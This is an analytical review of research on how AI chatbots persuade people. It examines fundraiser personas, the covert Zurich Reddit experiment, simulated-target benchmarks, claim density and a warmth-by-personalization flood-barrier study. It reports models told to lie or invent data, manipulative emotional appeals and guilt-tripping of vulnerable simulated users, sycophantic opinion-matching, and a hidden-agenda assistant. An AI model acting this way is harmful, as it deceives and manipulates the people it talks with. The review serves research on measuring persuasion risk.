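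Researchers can also withhold the label, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where participants chatted with a person or an AI without being told which. The researchers didn't ask them to guess either, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Participants could still have suspected which it was from how their partner wrote.

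Other prompts combine a persona with further instructions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the prompt for the first experiment told the model that participants knew it as an advisor, that it should build rapport and that it was allowed to lie. If participants accept its wrong answers, the cause could be the advisor label, the rapport or the lies.

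### Eight versions of one fundraiser

In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 360 people in the EU and the UK chatted for three minutes with GPT-4o, which played Alex, a fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity. Eight versions of Alex covered every combination of three traits. A separate group of 193 people chatted with the same versions and tried to identify the traits.

| Trait | Instructions for one version | Instructions for the other | Correctly identified |
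|---|---|---|---:|
| Attitude | Optimistic: tell success stories, always keep up hope | Pessimistic: focus on loss and death, never mention hope | 89% |
| Reasoning | Rational: use statistics and research | Emotional: use personal stories, grief and joy | 74% |
| Authority | Authoritative: make statements, say "we" | Submissive: apologize, ask questions, say "I" | 59% |

Each trait affected the content as well as the tone. For example, the pessimistic and optimistic versions gave people different reasons to donate. All eight versions also had instructions to make up realistic data or stories, so the experiment compared deceptive fundraisers with each other and can't show how much an honest one would have raised.

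Participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions of Alex (p = 0.07). Pessimistic versions tended to receive more than optimistic ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but the effect was small and borderline significant (p = 0.05). Participants also divided €10 between the wildlife charity and one they already liked. In that task, the pessimistic, authoritative and emotional Alex was one of the two versions that received the least, so it is too early to conclude that pessimism increases donations.

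The chatbot's authority made no significant difference to donations, but people often didn't notice whether it was authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter recognized the two optimistic, submissive versions as submissive, perhaps because optimism sounds confident. The donation result is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that people do perceive as authoritative.

The ratings of trust are more informative. Pessimism lowered trust in Alex by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37 points. Across all participants, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. If trust and competence really caused donations at those rates, pessimism should have reduced the average donation by

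0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92 ≈ €0.55

Donations tended to rise instead. Pessimism may have increased donations in some other way that outweighed the loss of trust. The link between trust and donations may also not be causal. Participants rated Alex after deciding how much to give, and people who have just given money to a cause may think better of the fundraiser. In either case, a safety test that used trust to measure persuasive power would have misidentified which versions were more persuasive.

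Genç and colleagues suggest that people donated to relieve the bad mood that the pessimistic versions had caused. They did not test this, and participants in a better mood gave more, by €0.52 per point. That could still fit their explanation if giving improved people's mood, but an experiment would have to measure mood before the donation to test this.

### Personas that match the user

Eder and colleagues tested whether a persona works better when it resembles the user. They first asked 1,000 people in the UK about their own personality and opinions. Each person then spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a GPT-5 model. The model was randomly assigned an outgoing or reserved personality and argued, also at random, for or against a proposal on that topic.

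People preferred a model that shared their opinion and found it more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. But their opinions moved further towards the model's side when it disagreed with them. In the feminism conversations too, the chatbot that seemed more persuasive did not change more minds.

Some of that difference may be a statistical artefact. Suppose someone's settled view is 1.0 on a scale where 0 is neutral, but they happen to answer 1.3 before the chat. Their next answer will probably be closer to 1.0 whatever the model says. A drop of 0.3 would look like persuasion if the model had argued against their view, and like resistance if it had argued for it. The study had no control group to measure this drift. The drift cancels out in the overall average because the model's side was assigned at random, so the average shift of about 0.2 points towards the model's side is more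 reliable.

The model's personality mattered less. Participants rated the outgoing model warmer than the reserved one (3.42 versus 3.03 out of 5) and talked with it longer (6.25 versus 5.68 turns), but the two models changed opinions equally. This agrees with the evidence from human canvassers that people can like a persuader more without being more persuaded.

Matching a persona to a user is also personalization, because choosing the match requires information about the user. In the experiment, matches arose by chance, but a company could use profiles to give introverts a reserved chatbot and extraverts an outgoing one. The results suggest that this would do worse than giving everyone the outgoing one, because introverts rated the reserved model lower for trust and competence than extraverts did, while the two groups gave the outgoing one similar ratings.

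If researchers only compare a matched persona with a plain chatbot, they can't tell whether any effect came from the persona itself or from its match with the user. To separate the two, they also need to show the same persona to people it doesn't fit, as Eder and colleagues did. Matching opinions is a further problem because a chatbot that adopts a user's views to resemble that user is being sycophantic.

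### Invented identities on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested invented identities and personalization together on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

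*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three conditions. In the first, replies were generic. In the second, they were personalized using the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had inferred from the poster's earlier posts. In the third, they came from a version of GPT-4o that the Zurich team had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post and used a language model to pick the best.

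Jaidka and Ahmed had another model label the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. It labeled 42.9% as claiming an identity for the author, 46.1% as referring to the identity of the person addressed, and 67.2% as doing at least one, which means about 22% did both. The 46.1% figure probably overstates how much tailoring there was, because the published examples include phrases such as "Teenagers" and "American tourists", which don't clearly describe the person addressed.

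Comparing the generic and personalized conditions could have shown what personalization added, but outsiders can't do this because the released comments aren't labeled by condition. None of the three conditions varied the invented identities separately, so even the complete data would not show how much those identities contributed. iAfrica reports that a draft of the results described the AI comments as three to six times more persuasive than human ones, judging by how often they changed someone's declared view. The team abandoned the draft before peer review, so the figure is not an established result.

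The experiment had serious ethical failings. The researchers didn't obtain informed consent, and they told the moderators about it only after it ended. They broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, profiled users without permission and let their accounts claim invented traumatic experiences. iAfrica also reports that the researchers falsely told the models in their prompts that users had consented.

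The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee's advice was not legally binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow it and that the principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and the team decided not to publish.

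### Simulated targets

Simulated users let researchers test manipulative chatbots without exposing real people to them. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuSafety, a test in which one language model tries to persuade another. The test contains 472 tasks with a harmful aim, such as a financial scam, and 100 neutral ones. GPT-4o played the target and, in part of the study, had one of five profiles: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious or resilient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the transcripts.

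A test with a simulated user measures a persuader's propensity to manipulate fairly well. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about the target's weaknesses, its score for manipulative emotional appeals on neutral tasks rose from 1.29 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. A model's tendency to exploit weaknesses is a concern even if the target is simulated. Real people might reply differently, though, and their replies could encourage or discourage the tactics.

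Comparisons between models need more care because Liu and colleagues scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, so the scores come from different sets of tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, refused most of the harmful tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in the rest.

PersuSafety provides much less evidence about efficacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o as persuader scored 4.08 against emotionally sensitive targets and 2.76 against resilient ones. The other three persuaders in this comparison also scored lowest against the resilient profile. Liu and colleagues conclude that resilience protects against unethical persuasion. But the target was a model following a profile that describes someone who resists, so the same result would appear even if resilience did nothing for real people.

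Simulated targets can also be too compliant. Liu and colleagues left out worthy aims such as charitable donations because their simulated targets agreed to them too easily. Real people are less generous; participants in the cancer charity experiment described earlier kept most of a ten-cent bonus.

### Profiles as an answer key

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on debates, psychological counselling and everyday requests. The debates came from r/ChangeMyView, the forum used in the Zurich experiment. For each debate, DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote a profile of the original poster from statistics on their interests and language. The same model then played that person for three rounds of conversation and rated the persuader's success on a nine-point scale.

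In the debates, letting the persuader see the profile raised its persuasion score by 18.24% on average. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people, personal data added only about 5% to the effect. The two percentages come from different scales, but a larger gain is likely in the simulation because the simulated user is built from the profile, so a persuader who can read it sees much of what shapes the user's responses. Real people have many reasons for their opinions that no profile contains.

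Han and colleagues also gave two persuaders the wrong profile, one as unlike the simulated user as possible. They report that this helped little, which is true on average across the three kinds of task. In the debates, however, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 4.81 with no profile, 5.17 with the wrong one and 5.87 with the right one. The wrong profile produced about 34% of the right profile's gain, (5.17 − 4.81) / (5.87 − 4.81). The instructions may explain some of these differences, because models that received the right profile were also told to plan before replying. Accurate information raised the debate score by 0.70 points compared with the wrong profile, rather than the 1.06 points found when comparing with no profile.

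### Whose susceptibility is it?

How easily a simulated user is persuaded depends on both its profile and the model playing it. Training chatbots to be helpful may make them agree too readily, but their wide knowledge may also make them better than most people at spotting false claims. Unlike real users, they have no money to lose and don't get bored during a conversation.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis (Roy, 2025), provides some evidence that a simulated user's susceptibility to persuasion depends partly on which model plays the user, not only on the assigned persona. Roy had nine models play both persuaders and skeptics with assigned personas, and compared the skeptics' beliefs before and after each argument. Some models were much easier to persuade than others. However, Roy measured belief change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which shows how much two probability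 distributions differ but not in which direction. A skeptic who moved away from the persuader's position would therefore also count as persuaded.

The choice of simulator could change which persuader looks more dangerous. If one simulator is easily moved by sympathy and another by statistics, a warm chatbot would seem more persuasive with the first and a factual one with the second, even if both simulators had the same profile.

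### Checking simulations against people

Han and colleagues compared their simulated users with real ones. In one test, they removed the original poster's last reply from real debates and had the simulator write a new one. The judge then rated how persuaded the person seemed. When a debate that had changed the poster's mind was paired with one that hadn't, the judge rated the first higher 66.9% of the time if the simulator had a profile and 60.5% if it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. When the judge read the real conversations, the figure was 96.0%. Since the judge was good at recognizing persuasion, the lower figures show that the simulator was not very good at predicting it.

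In a second test, five people had 50 conversations with a chatbot, and simulated versions of them talked with the same chatbot. The judge's persuasion scores for the real and simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.45. If the 50 conversations were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.65, but it should be wider because the conversations came from only five people. The comparison relied on the judge's scores for both groups, not on what the five people said about their opinions before and after the conversations.

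Better validation would use many more people and their own ratings. Researchers would first collect profiles, then randomly assign real people and their simulated counterparts to the same chatbots. They would also need to check that the simulation reproduces the differences between chatbots, because a correct average can hide errors in those differences. Suppose a plain chatbot and a warm one each move real people by 6 points, while simulated users move 4 points with the plain chatbot and 8 with the warm one. The average is 6 for both real and simulated users, but the simulation shows a 4-point effect of warmth that doesn't exist in real people.

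Researchers should also repeat the comparison with several simulators and with topics not used to develop the profiles. Existing experiments provide an easy first test. A simulation of Hackenburg and colleagues' British participants should reproduce both the small gain from personal data and the larger gain from asking the model for facts and evidence. Predicting an experiment's results before they are published is a stronger test, because published results may be in the simulator's training data.

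## Length, facts and speed as rival explanations

Changing a chatbot's tone, persona or knowledge of the user usually also changes how much it says. For example, the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer wrote replies 16% shorter than those of the original models. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, a warm one could seem unpersuasive only because it gave fewer facts.

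How much an AI says can mean the number of words, the number of factual claims or the speed at which they arrive. These are hard to vary separately, since longer replies usually contain more claims. The evidence so far favors the number of claims over length as an explanation for persuasion, but it is weaker than the strongest correlations suggest.

### Eight sets of instructions

In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Six others prescribed a strategy:

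- **Information:** present a lot of facts and evidence.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the user's views before arguing.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially people like the user.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the user's core values.
- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament.

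The eighth prompt described all of these and let the model choose.

The information prompt worked best, with a gain of 2.29 points over the basic prompt (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), compared with 1.37 for the next-best prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

Those two strategies are the closest of the eight to empathy and personalization. The deep-canvassing chatbot may have done worse because spending several of its turns on questions left it fewer for arguments, so the results don't necessarily mean that listening and tailoring put people off.

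### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues examined the role of information by counting the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o did the counting, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

The researchers then averaged the number of claims and the final opinion under each prompt. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.76. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be very weak or almost perfect. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

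Comparing prompts is better than comparing individual conversations, because an interested user might both lead the chatbot to make more claims and be easier to persuade. Randomly assigning the prompts removes that problem, but the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. A chatbot with the information prompt may also have written longer replies, sounded more like an expert or chosen more relevant arguments, and any of these could have produced the correlation.

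Another result from the same experiments suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. Having a second model pick the most promising reply at each turn, which made open-source chatbots 2.32 points more persuasive, added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

or about 15% of the gain. The rest must have come from something else about the chosen replies, perhaps including better claims.

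The number of claims also depends on the model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found 2.01 claims per message, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found 0.70 with the same persuasion prompt. The most obvious explanation is that the 2026 study used a newer model, but it did not compare the two models under controlled conditions. If newer models include more facts by default, instructing them to be warm or tell stories may displace more facts than it did in older models.

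### More claims, but less accurate ones

The most persuasive conditions were often the least accurate. A fact-checking model with web access rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the information prompt lowered the share rated accurate from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another, similar to the drop for GPT-4o described in the first section. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

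Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. The chatbots made an average of 22.1 claims in these conversations, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they made an average of 5.6 claims, and 16.0% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation among the 500, compared with about one across all conditions.

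The inaccurate claims may have been a by-product of saying more, rather than a cause of persuasion. The researchers told one version of Llama to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (a difference of −0.73 points, p = 0.16). This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But conditions with more inaccurate claims also weren't significantly more persuasive once the analysis adjusted for the total number of claims. If inaccuracy is only a by-product, making a chatbot more truthful would reduce deception without making it much less persuasive.

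### An AI at human speed

Stronger evidence about quantity comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which participants discussed UK policy with an AI or a human persuader. All the AI models used the information prompt. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still persuaded people more.

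For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours using a coaching tool. It showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's views, and what the AI would have written instead. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

The AI wrote much longer messages than the debaters and sent them almost instantly. The researchers therefore added a constrained AI, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. Its replies averaged 55 words. The table compares it with the others. The debaters' claim counts are estimated from the reported rise after coaching, about 1.6 claims or 54%.

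| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 37 | – |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 12 | −4.2 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.6 | −4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). People stayed for about as many turns with the constrained AI (6.4) as with the unconstrained one (6.5), so shorter conversations can't explain the drop.

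The constraint cut length, speed and content together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It had no condition in which the AI wrote long messages slowly or short ones quickly.

### Was it the facts?

Participants' ratings suggest that content mattered. On 0–100 scales, the constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned from the AI by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by 6.8 points and ratings of enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised them.

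The researchers also found that, across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When they included both the number of claims and the number of words in a statistical model, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

The coached debaters don't fit this account very well. They made fewer than half as many claims as the constrained AI but were equally persuasive. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios count as equal steps. If claims explained the whole gap between the two versions of the AI, the constrained AI should therefore have beaten the coached debaters by

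4.2 × ln(12 / 4.6) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points

The constrained AI didn't beat the debaters. Perhaps the debaters' claims were better, or they had other skills that made up for having fewer facts. The constraint may also have done more to weaken the AI than remove claims, for example by making it drop the explanations that connected them.

Even if the number of claims does affect persuasion, the implications for safety depend on why. Each claim might add a little weight to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In both cases, people could be responding to reasons. But they might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A chatbot could exploit that by piling up weak or false claims, which would be closer to manipulation.

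The data can't show which explanation is right, but they give some cause for concern. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

Speed itself could make an AI more persuasive, because a long message that arrives instantly gives people less time to think of objections. Psychologists expect opinions formed with less thought to fade faster. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which is some evidence against the idea that it succeeded by rushing people. But the remaining human effect was too small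 to distinguish from zero, so the comparison is imprecise.

### Shorter replies and replies without facts

Another way to separate the effects of length and facts is to remove one at a time. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this with 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it. In the standard version, their confidence fell by 10.9 points.

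One group's chatbot was told to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points, and halving the length did not detectably weaken the effect. Another group's chatbot was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

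The short version also tests the estimate of 0.30 points per claim from the British experiments. At that rate, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points (8.5 × 0.30). After adjustment for initial belief, the effect was 2.7 points larger, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger, which excludes the predicted loss. Conspiracy theories may differ from policy questions, and the two studies used different models to count claims. Still, a few relevant facts may produce most of the effect, with further ones adding little.

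Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so their study doesn't show that length is irrelevant. The version without facts also differed in other ways. Its opening messages contained many more stories and examples, and appealed more to empathy and to the harm that conspiracy beliefs cause, which might have put some people off. Still, the result suggests that stories and emotional appeals are a poor substitute for evidence, at least for this kind of belief.

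As in the feminism conversations, the chatbot persuaded people without being told to. When the researchers told it to inform people instead, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version.

The effect of facts can also depend on tone. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied both in an experiment with 304 Americans. Detailed replies contained at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while the others had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. A language model then rewrote each reply to sound more or less certain without changing its content. Detailed replies in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most overall. Very confident replies also moved beliefs towards the AI's position, but were less effective at getting people to switch sides. The experiment separates detail from confidence but not from length, since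 the detailed replies were presumably longer.

### Changing opinions and changing actions

Information seems to explain changes in opinion better than changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, an instruction to supply information was among the most effective of the eight strategies at changing attitudes, but the least effective at getting people to sign a petition. Across the strategies, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with attitude change, but its correlation with behaviour (−0.16) was not significantly different from zero.

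Some facts may still move people to act. The final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. The model had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked with a fundraiser.

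Facts about what a donation achieves tell potential donors what good their money would do, while general information about an issue may not. But the experiment can't show that these facts caused the difference, because participants also rated the AI higher on everything else the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and empathy.

### Personal data that changes the tone

Varying one factor that researchers want to study can accidentally change another, as well as length and facts. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found that giving models personal information made their replies more emotionally validating, even without any instruction to be warm.

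The researchers tested nine models on 250 requests for personal advice and 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model answered every question with and without a short profile of an invented user, which included details such as age, education and personality. Another language model judged which of the two replies was more validating. If the profile made no difference, the judging model should have picked the personalized reply about 50% of the time. The table gives the averages across the nine models.

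| Personalized reply chosen as… | Personal advice | "Did I behave badly?" |
|---|---:|---:|
| More validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| More tentative | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| More accepting of the user's view of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

These percentages measure how often one reply was more validating than the other, not by how much. On the advice questions, the validation figure ranged from 48.8% to 74.4% across models.

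On the advice questions, the personalized replies were much more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem. The profile therefore changed the substance of the advice as well as its tone, and did not simply make the replies more sycophantic.

Length is unlikely to explain these differences, because every prompt specified about 250 words. Kelley and Riedl also tested whether any extra text in the prompt would have a similar effect. In a debate task with one of the models, they replaced the profile with a description of Washington, DC that was about as long. The description did not make replies sound more open to the user's opinion, but one or two sentences of demographic information did.

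An experiment that compares a chatbot with and without personal data may therefore also compare a validating, tentative chatbot with a more direct one. The tentative language could hide a benefit of tailoring if it makes the chatbot less persuasive. The 0.43-point gain from personalization in the British experiments might be the net result of such opposing effects, although those chatbots had instructions to persuade and may have been less tentative.

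Kelley and Riedl used invented users and a language model as the judge, so they didn't measure how real people would respond. They point out that people may mistake a sympathetic, tentative reply for agreement even when a careful reading shows that it challenges them.

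## Experiments that vary warmth and personalization together

Personal data can also make a chatbot more validating, so researchers have to vary warmth and personalization independently to learn which changes people's minds. Two experiments do this. One measured persuasion after a single short conversation, and the other tracked people's feelings about a chatbot for four weeks.

### A budget for an invented flood barrier

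In the *Personalized to Persuade* experiment, 407 people in the UK considered a fictional city's plan to build a flood barrier called StormShield. They decided whether to approve the budget that experts recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then put questions to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, with a list of suggested questions to start from, and gave their decision and rating again. Because the researchers had invented both the city and the barrier, participants could not already have opinions about them.

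The assistant had hidden instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, but without openly disagreeing with them. It used the same counterarguments in every condition. The researchers varied two features of its style, which made four versions with about 100 participants each:

- **Warmth:** the warm assistant greeted participants, praised their questions ("Great question!") and used emojis.
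- **Contextualization:** the contextualized assistant mentioned the participant's background and explained its points with analogies and terms from that field. For a baker, it might have compared the barrier to an oven far too big for the shop.

The study measured persuasion by subtracting participants' second rating of their confidence in the experts from their first. The table gives averages adjusted for participants' personality, their familiarity with AI and how often they used it.

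| Assistant | Loss of confidence, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|
| Neutral, not contextualized | 11.75 (7.09 to 16.40) |
| Neutral, contextualized | 4.16 (−0.47 to 8.80) |
| Warm, not contextualized | 4.04 (−0.60 to 8.68) |
| Warm, contextualized | 8.15 (3.47 to 12.83) |

The plain assistant, which was neither warm nor contextualized, was the most persuasive. The researchers conclude that tests of AI persuasion should always include one. A test of only warm or contextualized assistants would have missed the largest effect in this experiment.

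### What an interaction of +11.25 means

The main analysis expresses these results as differences from the plain assistant. Warmth alone changed the loss of confidence by −7.16 points and contextualization alone by −7.06, and the interaction between them was +11.25. The assistant with both features therefore differed from the plain one by

−7.16 − 7.06 + 11.25 = −2.97 points

The +11.25 is how much better the combination did than the two separate losses would predict when added together, not its benefit over the plain assistant. The combination recovered most of the lost persuasiveness but was not more persuasive than the plain assistant.

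The paper also gives a difference of −3.60 for the same comparison. This figure comes from a simpler model that leaves out trust, in which the three coefficients are −7.71, −7.58 and +11.69. The coefficients above come from a model that holds participants' trust in the assistant constant, so they estimate how the assistants would differ if people trusted them equally.

One can recover the missing 0.63 points from the trust ratings. The first model estimates that each extra point of "emotional trust" changed the loss of confidence by −2.94 points, and each extra point of "competent trust" by +3.48. It also estimates how much each feature changed the two kinds of trust:

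- through warmth: 0.031 × (−2.94) + (−0.068) × 3.48 ≈ −0.33
- through contextualization: (−0.132) × (−2.94) + (−0.197) × 3.48 ≈ −0.30

Adding these to −2.97 gives −3.60. This is the better figure for the overall difference between the two assistants because it compares the randomly assigned groups without controlling for something the assistants might have changed.

The 95% interval for the combined version runs from −10.20 to 3.00, so that version could be anywhere from much less persuasive than the plain one to somewhat more persuasive. The researchers say the combination "restored" persuasiveness, which is a little stronger than this interval supports.

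### Is it really a crossover?

Warmth reduced persuasion by 7.71 points without contextualization and increased it by 3.99 points with contextualization. Similarly, contextualization reduced persuasion by 7.58 points when the assistant was neutral and increased it by 4.11 points when the assistant was warm. This is a crossover interaction, in which the direction of one factor's effect depends on the level of the other.

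Averaging hides such a pattern. Across both levels of the other feature, the average effect on persuasion was −1.86 points for warmth and −1.74 for contextualization, and neither was significant. Comparing only the plain and combined assistants would also have shown no significant difference.

The interaction was significant (p = 0.014), but its interval is wide, from 2.34 to 21.05. Some positive interaction was also likely from the start. If the two losses had simply added up, the combined assistant would have had an effect of 11.75 − 7.71 − 7.58 = −3.54 points, so it would have raised people's confidence in the experts it was arguing against. It is more natural to assume that each feature removes a share of the effect. Warmth and contextualization each left about a third of it, so both together would leave about a ninth, or 1.4 points. The interaction would still be about +5 points, the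 difference between 1.4 and −3.54.

The observed effect of 8.15 points is well above 1.4, but the two gains that make this a crossover are uncertain because both intervals include zero. The interval runs from −2.61 to 10.58 for adding warmth to contextualization, and from −2.49 to 10.71 for adding contextualization to warmth. The data also fit a simpler account in which any departure from the plain style subtracts several points and a second departure subtracts nothing more.

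The researchers suspect that people find it uncanny when a stiff assistant brings up their background, but natural when a chatty one does. If combining warmth and personalization really did work better than either alone, this would explain why. They did not ask participants whether the answers seemed uncanny, natural or relevant.

An earlier version of the paper analysed 380 of the 407 people. The researchers had removed the other 27 as outliers, partly because their confidence had changed by an unusual amount. Removing people based on the outcome can distort a randomized comparison, so the current analysis of everyone is preferable. Its standardized interaction is about a fifth smaller (0.203 instead of 0.259). In the earlier version, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI also lost more confidence in the experts, but this result is no longer significant.

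The experiment doesn't contradict the small gain from personal data (0.43 points) that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the interval for the average effect of contextualization runs from −6.41 to 2.94 points. Their chatbots could also use personal data to choose arguments, whereas in this experiment it changed only how the assistant explained them.

### Decisions did not follow confidence

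The share of participants who rejected the budget rose from 28.5% before the conversation to 66.6% afterwards. Of those who initially approved it, 57% switched to rejection, while 9.5% of those who initially rejected it switched to approval.

The assistant's style made no detectable difference to these decisions. The share of approvers who switched was 60% with the plain assistant, 54% with contextualization alone, 58% with warmth alone and 56% with both (p = 0.91). However, with about 70 approvers in each group, a difference between two groups would have to be around 16 percentage points to stand out clearly, so the experiment can rule out a very large effect of style but not a moderate one.

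More than half of the approvers changed their decision, even though average confidence in the experts fell by only 7 points. People may have kept most of their respect for the experts and still decided that the budget was too high. The assistant also ended its answers by encouraging them to reconsider the budget, the same decision they then had to make. Measuring a chatbot's influence with a confidence scale can therefore give a different result from measuring it with a vote.

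The 57% also can't be compared with a control group, because the assistant argued against the experts in all four conditions. Some participants might have changed their decision just from thinking about it for longer. Random changes of mind can't explain most of the switching, since so few people switched in the other direction. But the design doesn't support the paper's suggestion that people defer to an AI more than to an expert, because the assistant could answer questions and had the last word, while no expert could reply.

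### Trust stayed the same

Neither feature significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. On seven-point scales, average emotional trust ranged from 4.44 to 4.60 across the four groups, and average competent trust from 4.79 to 5.09. People who trusted the assistant more responded to it differently, but the researchers measured trust after the decision, so this difference can't establish why anyone changed their mind.

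Oddly, the two trust coefficients have opposite signs. At the same level of competent trust, people with more emotional trust lost less confidence in the experts. The researchers suggest that an assistant that seems warm but incompetent may drive people away from its advice. But the two kinds of trust were closely correlated, so it would be unwise to read much into either coefficient alone. Someone who was one point higher on both would have lost only about half a point more confidence (3.48 − 2.94).

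The "competent trust" scale also may not have measured competence. Its items were about whether the assistant was honest, had integrity and gave unbiased information, and someone can be honest but incompetent. Participants gave the assistant an average of 4.89 out of 7 on this scale, above the midpoint, although it was secretly arguing one side. This average is more useful to a safety evaluator than the coefficients, because it suggests that many people didn't notice the bias.

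### What else the two features changed

The fixed counterarguments are a strength of this experiment. Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, the warm assistant wrote answers as long as the neutral one's, so warmth can't have reduced persuasion by leaving less room for arguments. The researchers' measurements of the answers and participants' warmth ratings show that the answers still differed in other ways.

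| Assistant | Perceived warmth (1–7) | Words per answer | Reading ease |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral, not contextualized | 4.24 | 97.5 | 26.4 |
| Neutral, contextualized | 4.73 | 118.5 | 39.6 |
| Warm, not contextualized | 5.37 | 97.6 | 33.9 |
| Warm, contextualized | 5.46 | 118.8 | 44.3 |

Contextualized answers were about 21 words longer. Roughly half of the extra words came from the sentence that mentioned the participant's background, and the rest from longer explanations. Both features also raised the text's readability scores, even within the bullet points that set out the arguments, so the model worded the same arguments differently in each version.

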